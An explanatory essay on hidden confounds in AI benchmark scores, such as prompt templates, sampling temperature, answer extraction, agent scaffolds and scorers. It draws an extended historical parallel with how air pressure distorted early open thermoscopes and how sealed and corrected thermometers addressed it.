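# Hidden confounds in AI evaluation scores, and what the sealed thermometer teaches about removing them

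## What is a confounded measurement, and what goes into an AI test score?

The first thermometers, built by Italian scientists in the early 1600s, were open to the air, so the liquid in them moved with air pressure as well as temperature. A measurement is confounded when something other than what it is meant to measure changes the result without anyone noticing. Scores on tests of artificial intelligence (AI) can be confounded too. Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring a model's answers. The model is usually a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. If one model gets 80% on a benchmark and another gets 75%, the first may be better at that kind of task, but the difference may also have come from the wording of the instructions, the program that marked the answers, or the software that ran the test.

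### The vocabulary of measurement

The target quantity is what the measurer wants to find, such as a temperature or a model's ability at a kind of task. Metrologists, who study measurement, call it the measurand. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology maintains their standard dictionary, the International Vocabulary of Metrology, where *2.3 measurand* defines the term as "quantity intended to be measured". The reading is what the instrument shows, such as the height of a liquid in a tube or a percentage in a table of results.

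In AI testing, the target quantity is often vague from the start. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, which Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, observes that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. For example, people make claims about a system's mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering mathematics problems.

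An influence quantity is something other than the target quantity that changes the reading. JCGM's *2.52 influence quantity* defines it more narrowly, as a quantity that does not affect what is being measured but "affects the relation between the indication and the measurement result" (the "indication" is the reading). One of JCGM's examples is a micrometer, a gauge for small lengths, measuring a rod. If the micrometer warms up, its metal expands and it gives a different figure for an unchanged rod, so the micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity. If the rod warms up, the rod really is longer, and its temperature can be part of the definition of what is being measured, as in "the length of this rod at 20 °C". OIML's *influence quantity* (2022), an entry in the vocabulary of the international body for legal metrology, keeps an older, wider definition from 1993, which covers anything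 that affects the result but is not the quantity being measured. The wider definition suits AI tests better, because people disagree about which parts of an AI system are being measured and which are part of the measuring instrument.

A confound is an influence quantity that varies unnoticed between measurements, so that people mistake its effect for a difference in the target quantity. Air pressure always influences an open thermometer, but it confounds a comparison between Monday and Tuesday only if the pressure changed overnight and the observer did not know. An observer who records the pressure can correct for it, and it is then no longer a confound, although it still moves the liquid as much as before. An observer can measure the size of such an effect by holding the target quantity constant and changing the influence quantity. JCGM's *4.22 variation due to an influence quantity* defines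 the result as the difference in the reading when the influence quantity takes two values in turn. For an AI test, this means giving the same model the same questions under, say, two sets of instructions.

### Random error averages out and a confound does not

Readings also vary for no reason that anyone can trace. JCGM defines random error as the component that changes unpredictably over repeated measurements, and its average is generally assumed to be zero. Suppose that one run of a benchmark gives the reading

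q + b + e,

where q is the value that the evaluator is after, b is the shift that the test conditions cause and e is the random error of that run. Averaging n independent runs under the same conditions leaves q and b as they were, and reduces the typical size of the error from σ to σ/√n. If single runs scatter by 2 percentage points, averages of 16 runs scatter by half a point. But an unclear instruction that costs the model 5 points costs it 5 points in every run, and the average of a thousand runs is still 5 points too low.

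When two models take the test many times, the difference between their average scores approaches (q₁ − q₂) + (b₁ − b₂). Any confound is in the second bracket, which is zero if both models are tested under the same conditions and those conditions shift both scores by the same amount. An evaluator can keep the conditions the same, but has to check that they shift both scores equally.

Random error in AI tests can be large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on new models, found that a model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, could differ by about six percentage points between runs with an identical set-up. Evaluators therefore usually run this benchmark between 8 and 32 times and average the results, which reduces e but leaves b unchanged.

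### From one question to a percentage

GPQA-Diamond is about as simple as benchmarks get, since each item is a question with four possible answers. The evaluator puts each question and its options into a prompt template, which is a fixed set of instructions. The full text the model receives, called the prompt, may begin with a system message, a general instruction that applies to everything after it. Epoch AI compared four public programs that run this benchmark, and no two of them had the same set-up.

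| Program | Instructions around the question | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Request for the correct answer, then "Let's think step by step" | None | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step; the last line must be "Answer:" and a letter | Varies with the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Question and options first, then a request for the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
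| Groq's openbench | Same rule for the last line, no request to think step by step | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The last column concerns the next step, in which the model produces its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns these numbers into probabilities, and then it draws one token at random according to them. The temperature t controls how random the draw is:

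probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/t) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/t).

If a model is about to write either C or B, and the number for C is higher by 1, it writes C 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest number. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that the answers can vary from run to run even at zero. One cause is how the company running the model groups requests together. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, also tells evaluators to report how much reasoning they let a model do before it answers.

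The model's reply may run to several paragraphs, so a program has to extract the answer from it. The program usually searches for a pattern of characters that the evaluator has written, and this search can miss a correct answer. The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives an example with mathematics problems in which the code looks for a final line in a set form. If it finds none, it records "No answer" and marks the item incorrect, so a model that solves the problem but words its final line differently scores zero.

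Next, the scorer turns the answer into a mark. It can be a rule, a program or a second model, and it includes the extraction step. For a multiple-choice question, it only has to compare two letters. Open answers are harder to score. "2x+3" and "3+2x" are the same expression, but a program that compares characters will treat them as different, so the UK AISI example uses a language model to judge whether they are equivalent. Inspect's ready-made grader for factual answers has the model under test mark its own answers unless the evaluator names another model. Someone who tests two models with this default therefore changes the scorer along with the model.

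Finally, the evaluator averages the results. Each of the 198 questions is worth about half a percentage point, so if the extraction missed ten correct answers, the score would fall by about five points. The evaluator also decides how to handle replies that never arrived because of a technical fault. In an experiment on companies that host models, Epoch AI counted these as wrong after three retries, but for its regular published results it normally makes sure that no such faults remain.

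If the model tries each question several times, the evaluator also has to choose how to combine the attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a system that succeeds in 75% of its attempts and gets three attempts at a task. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. An evaluator could correctly report 42%, 75% or 98% for the same system, because each figure measures something different.

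### What changes when the model is an agent

More and more benchmarks use tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program. For these tasks, the model needs tools and other software to operate them. An agent is a system that works towards a goal in this way, choosing each step itself. A notice in the US Federal Register (2026) describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model together with scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. This software, called the scaffold, builds the model's input, runs its tools, handles errors and determines when to stop.

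Many papers call the scaffold a "harness", which causes some confusion because the word also refers to the infrastructure that assigns tasks and collects scores. Anthropic calls the first an "agent harness" and the second an "evaluation harness", and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

UK AISI's example of an agent task is a hacking exercise called Capture the Flag, in which the agent has to find text hidden on a Linux computer. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and a list of the available tools. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to run a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it in a sandbox (an isolated machine where the agent can do no damage), adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back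 to the model. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

The evaluator has made a choice at every point of this loop. In the UK AISI example, the agent gets two tools, one for the command line and another for running Python code. It may submit three answers, and the conversation may not exceed 30 messages, so a model that would have found the flag in its 35th message fails. The scorer passes any submission that contains the flag, whatever else is in it. The evaluator could also replace this loop with a commercial scaffold, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, without changing the model or the task. Because each step starts from the result of the one before, an early mistake can affect every later step. A cut-off error message near the start may make an agent fail the whole task, whereas a similar problem in a multiple-choice test would affect only one question.

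The scorer can also examine either the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, or the outcome, which is the state in which the agent left the machine. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends the conversation by announcing "Your flight has been booked", but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. A scorer may also require something that the task description left out. Anthropic gives the example of a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asks for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests look for it in one particular place. A capable agent can fail such a task just by saving the script somewhere else.

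### The score as a function of model, scaffold and scorer

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, put all this into a compact notation. With h for the scaffold, where they use the letter c, a score is

S(m, h, j),

the score of model m under scaffold h as marked by scorer j. For a plain question-and-answer test, h stands for the prompt template and the sampling settings. Inspect has much the same division, since each of its evaluations consists of a dataset, a "solver" that produces the answers and a scorer. The notation takes the tasks and the computers as given, which is a simplification, because the computers can matter too.

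A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. Each score S(m, h₀, j₀) is for a model m run with one particular scaffold h₀ and graded by one particular scorer j₀, but Zhang and colleagues point out that readers treat it as a property of the model alone.

It is at its plainest when two scores come from different scaffolds. Say that model m₁ gets 70% under scaffold h₁, and model m₂ gets 62% under scaffold h₂, with the same scorer. The gap is 8 points. Now someone runs m₂ under h₁ and it gets 69%. The gap then splits into two parts:

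S(m₁, h₁, j) − S(m₂, h₂, j) = [S(m₁, h₁, j) − S(m₂, h₁, j)] + [S(m₂, h₁, j) − S(m₂, h₂, j)] = 1 + 7.

One point comes from changing the model and seven come from changing the scaffold. Without the extra run nobody could have known. (Running m₁ under h₂ might give a different split, if one of the models happens to work especially well with one of the scaffolds.)

One remedy is to give every model the same scaffold and the same scorer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends without reservation that the scorer be the same. Its advice on prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test, because a model's score with a prompt that suits it badly is little evidence of what it could do with a better prompt.

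Even when every model uses the same scaffold, the score may not measure the model. Zhang and colleagues examined ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to download many pages of trade records, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. On its published leaderboard, two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. Every entrant used the same scaffold, which handled the paging, retries, duplicate removal and submission, so the models had almost nothing to get wrong.

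## How did air pressure get into early thermometers, and how was it removed?

The thermometer developed from the thermoscope, which showed heat by the expansion of trapped air. Nobody knows for certain who made the first thermoscope. *From the thermoscope to the thermometer*, by the Museo Galileo in Florence, lists four people whom historians have credited with it: Galileo, the Paduan physician Santorio Santorio, Robert Fludd and Cornelius Drebbel. Hollerbach (2023), in *Sanctorius Sanctorius and the Origins of Health Measurement*, describes how Galileo, Santorio and others gradually turned an old pneumatic device into an instrument for measuring heat in the early seventeenth century. Philo of Byzantium and Hero of Alexandria had already described the principle in antiquity.

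### The parts of a thermoscope

A thermoscope is a glass bulb with a narrow tube below it that stands in an open vessel of water. *Evolution of the Thermometer* (Bolton, 1900) quotes a 1638 letter in which Benedetto Castelli recalls seeing Galileo use one in a lecture about 35 years earlier. The bulb was the size of a hen's egg, and the tube was as wide as a straw and about two spans long (a span is the width of a spread hand). Galileo warmed the bulb in his hands, which made the air in it expand, and then turned the glass upside down with the end of the tube in the water. As the bulb cooled, the air in it contracted, and water rose in the tube to a span above the level in the vessel.

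From then on the trapped air responded to the heat, and the water only served as a pointer. When the bulb warmed, the air expanded and pushed the water down. When it cooled, the water rose, so a high level meant cold, the opposite of a modern thermometer. Jean Leurechon, a French Jesuit whose 1624 book contains the first known use of the word "thermometer", reported that the water fell at once if somebody laid a hand on the bulb or breathed on it. In winter the water nearly filled the tube, and in a hot summer it was so low that it was hardly visible.

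Some owners added a scale. Leurechon's readers could draw a line along the tube and divide it into eight degrees, each with eight smaller parts. Santorio found the two ends of his scale by putting snow on the bulb and then holding a candle flame to it.

### Why a thermoscope is also a barometer

The atmosphere presses on the open water in the vessel and pushes it up the tube. The trapped air presses down on it from above, and the water in the tube has a weight of its own. The column comes to rest where these balance:

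P = p + w,

where P is the pressure of the atmosphere, p is the pressure of the trapped air and w is the pressure that the weight of the column exerts. If the column is 20 cm high, w is about 20 hectopascals (hPa, the unit on weather maps). The atmosphere at sea level exerts 1013 hPa on average, so p is almost the same as P, and a first calculation can leave w out.

The volume V of a fixed amount of air is proportional to T/P, where T is the temperature in kelvins, counted from absolute zero (20 °C is 293 K). For small changes this gives

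dV/V = dT/T − dP/P.

The height of the water depends only on the volume of the air, V. The air expands by 1% if the absolute temperature rises by 1% or if the pressure falls by 1%. The water drops by the same amount in both cases, so an observer who sees only the water cannot tell which one happened.

Suppose a room stays at 20 °C while a storm approaches and the pressure falls from 1013 to 983 hPa. The trapped air expands by a factor of 1013/983, or about 3%. At constant pressure, the air would have to warm by 3% of 293 K, or about 9 degrees, to expand that much. The observer would therefore conclude that the room had warmed from 20 to 29 °C.

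The weight of the water makes little difference to this result. It makes the column move less than the simple formula predicts, but it reduces movements due to heat and pressure alike. The water stands at the same level whenever (P − w)/T has the same value. With a column that ends up 20 cm high, the false warming is 293 × (993/963 − 1), or 9.1 degrees, compared with 8.9 from the simple calculation.

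Carrying the instrument uphill lowers the air pressure on it, as a storm does, because less air lies above it. *A propos du tricentenaire de Pascal*, a 1924 article, explains that mercury is about 10,464 times as dense as air, so on a short climb a mercury barometer falls by 1 mm for every 10.5 m. That is 1/760 of normal pressure, and a thermoscope would register it as a warming of about 0.4 degrees. On a climb of about 1,000 m, the pressure falls by roughly a tenth, the trapped air expands by 11%, and the false warming exceeds 30 degrees. Mountain air is usually several degrees colder than valley air, but the water in the tube would still go down, as if the air were much hotter. Bolton therefore thinks "baro-thermoscope" would be a better name.

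### Which comparisons went wrong

Leurechon recommended his thermometer for comparing the temperatures of two rooms, two days, or the extremes of two years. It could also test the strength of a fever. Changes in air pressure distort some of these comparisons more than others. Two rooms on the same floor have the same pressure at the same hour, so any difference between their readings comes from temperature. A test for fever takes minutes at most, and the pressure barely changes in that time. Between two days, pressure can change by 30 hPa, which confounds the comparison. *The World's First Meteorological Network (1654-1670) and Experimental Scientific Society (1657-1667)* (Bertolin and Camuffo, 2017) concludes that the thermoscope could measure relative differences only over short periods.

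Short measurements could still go wrong for other reasons. Santorio used a concave mirror to direct moonlight onto the bulb of a thermoscope, hoping to refute astrologers who claimed that the moon sends out cold rays. He reported a rise of 10 degrees on his scale in ten pulse beats, compared with 120 degrees in one beat for sunlight. Hollerbach notes that the full moon lights the earth 440,000 times more weakly than the sun, so the 10 degrees must have come from something else, perhaps still air around the instrument. Air pressure is an unlikely cause, since it hardly changes in ten pulse beats.

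Galileo's friend Giovanni Francesco Sagredo came close to a systematic test. In April 1615, he wrote that he had made three thermoscopes of different sizes and watched them for a year, sometimes eight times a day. He was surprised that they never differed by more than two or three degrees. These degrees were small, as Sagredo had put snow at 100 and the greatest heat of summer at 360 in a letter two months earlier. If that summer heat was about 35 °C and the three instruments had the same scale, a 30 hPa fall in air pressure would have shifted each of them by more than 60 of his degrees.

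Sagredo could not have learned this from the agreement among the three instruments, because the same atmosphere acted on all of them and moved their readings together. He did notice that thin glass responded faster than thick glass, and he suspected that wine and water behaved differently in the tube. He could find those influences by comparing the instruments because they varied from one to the next. To find an influence that all three shared, he would have needed a different kind of instrument.

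### Torricelli, Pascal and the mountain

Such an instrument appeared in 1644. Physics Today's *Torricelli's barometer* notes that until then most scholars, including Galileo, shared Aristotle's belief that air could not weigh on the earth. In the spring of that year, Evangelista Torricelli filled a glass tube with mercury, closed the open end with a finger, turned the tube over and put that end into a basin of mercury. According to Museo Galileo, the column sank to a height of about 76 cm and stopped. Torricelli thought the space above it was empty and that the air pressing on the basin held the mercury up. In a letter to Michelangelo Ricci on 11 June, he wrote that the experiment proved air has weight.

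Torricelli's tube looks much like a thermoscope, with a closed top, a column of liquid and an open basin, but it has no air at the top to expand when the room gets warmer. The column therefore responds to atmospheric pressure and only very slightly to heat. Anyone who put the two instruments side by side could now check whether pressure had helped move the water in the thermoscope. If the water and the mercury had both fallen, a drop in pressure was at least part of the cause. Before 1644, people could have suspected that air pressure affected the water, but they had no way to show that the pressure had changed, or by how much. Torricelli and other early users soon noticed that the height of the mercury varied with the hour, the season and the place.

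The French mathematician Blaise Pascal wanted to know whether air pressure was lower on a mountain, as it should be if the air's weight causes it. His brother-in-law, Florin Périer, lived near the Puy de Dôme, a mountain in central France, and did the experiment there in September 1648. Linda Hall Library's *Florin Périer* describes how he left one tube of mercury at a convent and took another to the summit, where the mercury stood three inches lower. He repeated the reading at several places on the summit, watched the mercury rise again on the way down, and found that the two tubes agreed when he got back. The mercury in the convent tube had stayed at the same height all day, which ruled out a change in the weather as the cause of the fall.

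Pascal published Périer's letter that same year and added a list of consequences, including a method for finding which of two distant places is higher and "the lack of certainty that is in the thermometer". He wrote that the water could rise as the air got warmer and fall as it got colder, even if nobody had moved the instrument. Both movements are in the wrong direction for an air thermoscope. A warming of 3 degrees expands the trapped air by 1%, so the water rises only if atmospheric pressure increases by more than 10 hPa, which is well within the range of ordinary weather.

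In *A History of the Thermometer and Its Use in Meteorology* (1966), W. E. Knowles Middleton pointed out a gap in Pascal's inference. The mountain experiment shows that pressure changes with height, so it discredits a thermometer carried uphill. A thermometer that stays in one place goes wrong only if pressure also changes with time, and the mercury level in Périer's tube at the convent did not change that day. Pascal did hold that pressure changes with time. In a passage quoted in *Air Pressure Experiments*, he concludes that the air is "heavier at some times than at others" and, separately, that it weighs more in some places than in others.

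### How the Florentine thermometer kept the pressure out

Once instrument makers knew of the problem, they could either shut the atmosphere out or measure its pressure and correct for it. The sealed thermometer came from Florence, and most historians credit it to Ferdinando II de' Medici, Grand Duke of Tuscany. He put alcohol, then called spirit of wine, into a glass bulb with a narrow tube rising from it, and melted the top of the tube shut. As the alcohol warms, it expands and climbs the tube.

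Ferdinando and his brother Leopoldo founded the Accademia del Cimento, a society for experiments, in 1657, and it published a description of these thermometers ten years later. Its standard model had 100 degrees, marked on the glass with beads of enamel. The makers put in just enough alcohol for the level to stay above 20 degrees in snow and below 80 in the midsummer sun. The academy preferred alcohol to water because it reacted sooner to small changes in temperature and did not freeze.

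This design replaced the thermoscope's trapped air with a liquid and its open tube with a closed one. Bertolin and Camuffo regard the closed tube as what set the design apart from earlier instruments. But the liquid did more to remove the effect of air pressure, because liquids are very hard to compress. Even an open tube of alcohol would have been almost free of the confound. When the pressure on alcohol falls by 30 hPa, the alcohol expands by only about 3 parts in a million, while a warming of one degree expands it by about 1,100 parts in a million. The pressure drop would therefore look like a warming of about 0.003 degrees, compared with 9 degrees for air.

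Jean Rey, a physician in south-western France, had already described an open liquid thermometer to the scholar Marin Mersenne in a letter of 1 January 1632. It was a small round flask with a long, thin neck, which he filled with water up to the neck and put in the sun or in the hands of a feverish patient. Air pressure still influenced it, as Bolton objects, but a fall of 30 hPa would have changed the reading by less than a hundredth of a degree. Rey had removed nearly all of the effect of air pressure twelve years before Torricelli's experiment, apparently without knowing that it was a problem. Mersenne did not see the value of the design, and nobody adopted it.

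Closing the tube was still useful, because alcohol evaporates. Losing 1% of it would lower the level about as much as a cooling of 9 degrees, and in an open tube the loss would continue month after month. A long record would then have shown a steady cooling that never happened. The makers left some air above the alcohol so that it would not boil, but the glass separated this air from the weather outside. (The atmosphere could still squeeze the bulb a little, since glass gives slightly under pressure.)

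The French physicist Guillaume Amontons took the other route at the end of the century. He kept air as the sensing substance and used a barometer to correct for atmospheric pressure. His thermometer had air trapped in a bulb at the bottom, with mercury above it in a tube that was open at the top. The trapped air supported both the mercury and the atmosphere, so its pressure was the sum of the two. If the air's volume hardly changes, that pressure is proportional to its absolute temperature. Suppose the mercury stands 30 cm high on a day when the barometer reads 76 cm. The pressure of the trapped air is then 106 cm of mercury. The next day the barometer reads 74 cm and the thermometer reads 32 cm. The sum is still 106 cm, so the temperature is the same. Without the barometer, the extra 2 cm would have looked like a warming of between 5 and 6 degrees.

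The correction requires two readings and an addition each time, and any error in the barometer reading causes an error in the temperature. But it lets the maker keep using air, which expands far more than alcohol for the same warming. Later makers combined the two solutions. They soon sealed the open end of such air thermometers as well (Machin, 2024, *Evolution of temperature measurement*).

### The Medici weather network

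From 1654 the Medici brothers used the Florentine thermometer at eleven weather stations they set up, seven in Italy and the others in Innsbruck, Warsaw, Osnabrück and Paris. Pratt (2012), in *Earliest instrumental temperature record recovered in Italy*, reports that they wanted to know whether temperature differed between countries, between town and countryside, and between mountains and plains. Monks and Jesuit priests read the thermometers every three to four hours. They had made about 40,000 readings by 1670, when Ferdinando died and the observations ended.

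An open thermoscope would have been useless for comparing mountains with plains. One of the stations was at Vallombrosa, a monastery about 1,000 m above sea level. A thermoscope whose scale was marked in Florence would have read more than 30 degrees too warm there. By comparison, Bertolin and Camuffo put the difference between Vallombrosa's yearly average temperatures then and now at 1.4 degrees.

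Each station had a pair of small thermometers with 50 degrees, one on a north-facing wall and one on a south-facing wall. Giuseppe Mariani, a glassblower nicknamed "il Gonfia" (the Blower), made all of them. When two of them reached Antonio Terillo in Parma in December 1654, he kept them side by side in a room and saw that they moved together before he hung them outside his windows. In modern tests on 17 surviving thermometers of this type, the readings had a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Museo Galileo's *Fifty-degree thermometer* adds that the academy had more sensitive models, but different copies of this one had the advantage of giving comparable readings. Thermometers of other sizes had degrees of other sizes, so readings were comparable only within the same model.

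### Did the Florentines seal the tube because of air pressure?

Sources disagree about whether Ferdinando's thermometer was sealed before or after Torricelli discovered air pressure. Machin and Pratt both date the sealed thermometer to 1654, ten years after Torricelli's experiment. Bertolin and Camuffo credit it to Ferdinando and Torricelli in 1641. They also write that the new instrument had to avoid the influence of pressure, although they date Torricelli's discovery of that pressure to 1643. If the 1641 date is right, the Florentines cannot have sealed the tube in response to the barometer.

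The date 1641 probably comes from the academy's diary. An entry for 20 June 1657 records that a thermometer made sixteen years earlier was cut open with a diamond. The Florentines made two kinds of thermometer. One had a scale along its tube, and the other was a closed vessel of alcohol with floating glass balls that sank one after another as the alcohol warmed and became less dense. Torricelli described thermometers with such balls to the French traveller Balthasar de Monconys in 1646, and Whipple Museum's *Early Thermometers and Temperature Scales* counts this as the earliest known description of a sealed liquid-in-glass thermometer. Monconys's notes of what he heard don't mention the kind with a scale. Middleton concluded that the 1641 thermometer had balls in it, and he found no firm evidence for the kind with a scale before 1654.

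Bolton believes that Ferdinando had a sealed thermometer with a scale by 1644 and used it in experiments on hatching eggs. *A History of Thermodynamics* says that enclosed instruments existed by the 1630s. Its account of this period deserves less trust, because it also describes Galileo's thermoscope as a vessel with floating bulbs, a device the Whipple Museum says he did not invent. The Florentines were probably sealing glass vessels of alcohol by 1641, and they certainly had thermometers with scales in 1654, perhaps some years earlier.

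Air pressure may have been a motive for the later instrument. Bolton thinks Ferdinando was "probably" guided by an experiment in which some Florentines took a U-shaped tube up a tower. One arm of the tube was open, and the other ended in two bulbs with a tiny opening at the tip. At the foot of the tower they poured in liquid until it stood equally high in both arms, then melted the tip shut, taking care not to warm the air in the bulbs. At the top, the liquid had sunk in the closed arm and risen in the open one. They had kept the temperature of the trapped air as steady as they could and changed only the pressure.

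This experiment shows that people in Florence understood the fault of the open thermoscope, but Bolton gives no date for it and no document connecting it with Ferdinando's thermometer. The academy's reasons for choosing alcohol, as Bolton quotes them, were its sensitivity and its resistance to frost. Preventing evaporation was reason enough to close the tube, so someone who had never heard of air pressure could have built the same instrument. Its design is therefore no evidence of what Ferdinando intended. He may have wanted to exclude air pressure in 1654, but nobody has shown that he did, and it is unlikely that he wanted to in 1641.

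### Did Santorio build sealed instruments first?

*The Weight of the Air* (Bigotti, 2018) argues that Santorio, who worked a generation before the academy, was already explaining all effects related to the vacuum by air pressure in 1612, and that this understanding led him to build the first thermometers that worked as sealed devices. Historians have usually assumed that air pressure made Santorio's measurements unreliable. If Bigotti is right, that assumption is wrong for at least some of Santorio's instruments.

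Hollerbach calls this "an entirely different view" and does not adopt it. Bolton's older account also describes Santorio's tube as standing in a small open vessel of water. Similarly, the historian Guglielmo Libri believed that a 1611 manuscript by the Roman engineer Telioux described a thermoscope independent of air pressure. Bolton found that the drawing Libri published did not match the description and was obviously wrong.

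Even if Santorio did explain suction by the weight of the air, he may not have known that this weight changes from day to day. He would have needed to know that to seal an instrument against these changes. He could have learned it from a barometer, but he died in 1636, before the barometer was invented.

Sealing an air thermoscope would also have limited what it could measure. Suppose Santorio had closed the lower vessel and left some air above the water. If a patient warmed only the upper bulb, the air there would expand and push the water down as before, whatever the weather. But if the whole room became warmer, the air at both ends would warm equally and push against the water from both sides. In a room that warmed by 9 degrees, a 20 cm column would move by less than a centimetre. This instrument could have measured a fever, one of Santorio's main purposes, but it would have been very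 poor at measuring the temperature of the air, which he also wanted to know.

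## What did sealing leave unsolved?

Sealing the tube stopped changes in air pressure from moving the liquid, but air pressure could still cause errors by changing the temperature at which makers marked the scale and by squeezing the glass. Thermometers with neither fault still disagreed in the middle of the scale, and nobody could tell which was right because nobody had a known true temperature to compare them with.

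### How the weather got into the scale

Thermometer makers usually looked for two fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as ice melting and water boiling. They marked both on the tube and divided the distance between them into equal degrees. The instrument maker Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit had read of Amontons's finding that water boils at a constant temperature. *Experimenta circa gradum caloris liquorum nonnullorum ebullientium instituta* (1724) describes how Fahrenheit built a mercury thermometer to see this for himself, and gives the boiling point of rain water as 212 degrees.

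He soon had to qualify this, because further experiments showed that the boiling point stays the same only as long as the air pressure does. Water boils when its vapour is strong enough to push back the air above it, so it boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is low. Fahrenheit proposed a barometer based on this effect. An observer would put a special thermometer in boiling water and read the air pressure, in inches of mercury, from a scale on its upper tube.

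Makers marked the scale using the boiling point of water, which changes with air pressure. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc found that it rises by 1.59 °F when the barometer goes from 29.5 to 30.5 inches. If a maker marks the boiling point with the barometer at 29 inches instead of 29.8, the water boils about 1.3 °F below 212 °F, but the maker still writes 212 beside the mercury. The thermometer then reads 1.3 °F too high near the boiling point and about 0.2 °F too high at 62 °F. This error is fixed at calibration, unlike that of an open thermoscope, which changes from day to day. Repeating the readings won't expose it, but comparing the thermometer with one from another workshop might.

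London's thermometers disagreed, and in 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee, including De Luc and Henry Cavendish, to look into it. In *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* (1777), Heberden, Planta and colleagues noted that even the best makers placed the boiling point two or three degrees Fahrenheit apart. When they put several makers' thermometers in steam under the same conditions, the highest and lowest readings differed by 3¼ degrees.

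The committee blamed the lack of an agreed pressure for marking the boiling point and differences in how much makers heated the mercury in the tube. Mercury expands by one part in 11,500 for each degree Fahrenheit. If the mercury in a 180-degree length of tube is 100 °F cooler than the bulb, the thermometer reads 180 × 100/11,500, or about 1.6 degrees, too low.

The committee advised makers to mark the boiling point with the thermometer in the steam of a closed pot, nearly all of its mercury inside, when the barometer stood at 29.8 inches. Makers who didn't want to wait for the right weather could use a table of corrections. With the barometer at 29 inches, they put the 212-degree mark above the observed point by 7 thousandths of the distance between freezing and boiling. That distance covers 180 degrees, so the correction is 1.3 degrees, as De Luc's rule predicts.

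Even after the correction, the committee's readings in steam differed from day to day, usually by no more than a quarter of a degree but once by 0.65, and its members admitted they did not know why. University of Cambridge's *Royal Society committee on thermometry* describes the change from boiling water to steam as the committee's lasting contribution.

Boiling water was a poor temperature standard even at constant pressure. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book of the same name by the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang, gives several examples. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found in 1812 that water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and at 100.0 °C in a metal one. After De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, the water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. Steam's temperature was much steadier. In 1842, François Marcet heated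 water past 105 °C and found that the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100 °C.

But the steam point also has a hidden condition. Around 1880 John Aitken found that steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature if the air contains no dust. Nobody had noticed because ordinary air always contains enough dust to prevent this. Dust was an influence quantity, but it had never become a confound because it had never varied enough to matter.

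### Pressure on the glass

Outside pressure still squeezes a sealed bulb and forces the liquid up the tube. Soule's *Note on the Practical Correction of Deep-Sea Reversing Thermometers* gives an error of about 0.01 °C per metre of depth for an unprotected deep-sea thermometer, so at 1,000 m it would read about 10 °C too high. Ten metres of water press about as hard as the whole atmosphere, so a 30 hPa change in air pressure would move the same thermometer by only about 0.003 °C.

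Instrument makers solved the problem of water pressure by sealing the thermometer a second time. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, has a picture of a deep-sea thermometer that Negretti and Zambra made in 1857, with an extra glass envelope to protect the mercury reservoir.

Measuring the effect in a laboratory was difficult because compression also heats most substances. *Note on the Temperature Changes due to Compression* describes tests of thermometers from the *Challenger*, a British ship that surveyed the oceans in the 1870s. A pressure of 3½ tons per square inch, roughly that at a depth of 5 km, raised the reading of one thermometer by 1.8 °F. When the experimenter surrounded its bulb with more than half an inch of lard, the same pressure raised the reading by 5 °F because the compressed lard had warmed. Much of the rise was therefore real warming, which the thermometer recorded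 correctly. Someone who attributed all of it to the effect of pressure on the glass would have overcorrected readings from the sea, where such heat escapes into the surrounding water.

### Correcting for pressure

To correct an open air thermometer with a barometer, as Amontons did, an observer has to know how strongly pressure moves the liquid. Camuffo (2021), in *An unusual Barothermometer*, gives the general rule. If H is the height of the liquid, T the temperature and P the air pressure, then

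ΔH = a₁ΔT − a₂ΔP,

where Δ means "change in" and a₁ and a₂ are constants that belong to the particular instrument. A barometer supplies ΔP, but the observer also needs a₂.

For Amontons, a₂ was 1 because both of his instruments held mercury and the volume of the trapped air hardly changed. With another liquid, or with air that expands freely, he would have had to find the constant by experiment.

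The correction worked, but few people kept using it. It required an extra reading, and Camuffo says the instrument also lacked a well-defined scale and wasn't portable. Moisture in the trapped air could condense and change the pressure, although Machin notes that dry air gave reproducible results. Liquid-in-glass thermometers by Fahrenheit and others replaced the instrument between 1730 and 1740.

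Giovanni Poleni of Padua was an exception. He kept a temperature record with the same Amontons thermometer from 1725 until he died in 1761. Better instruments were on sale for much of that time, but he wanted the record to be consistent. A new thermometer could have introduced a jump that later readers might mistake for a change in climate.

### Measuring pressure with a pair of thermometers

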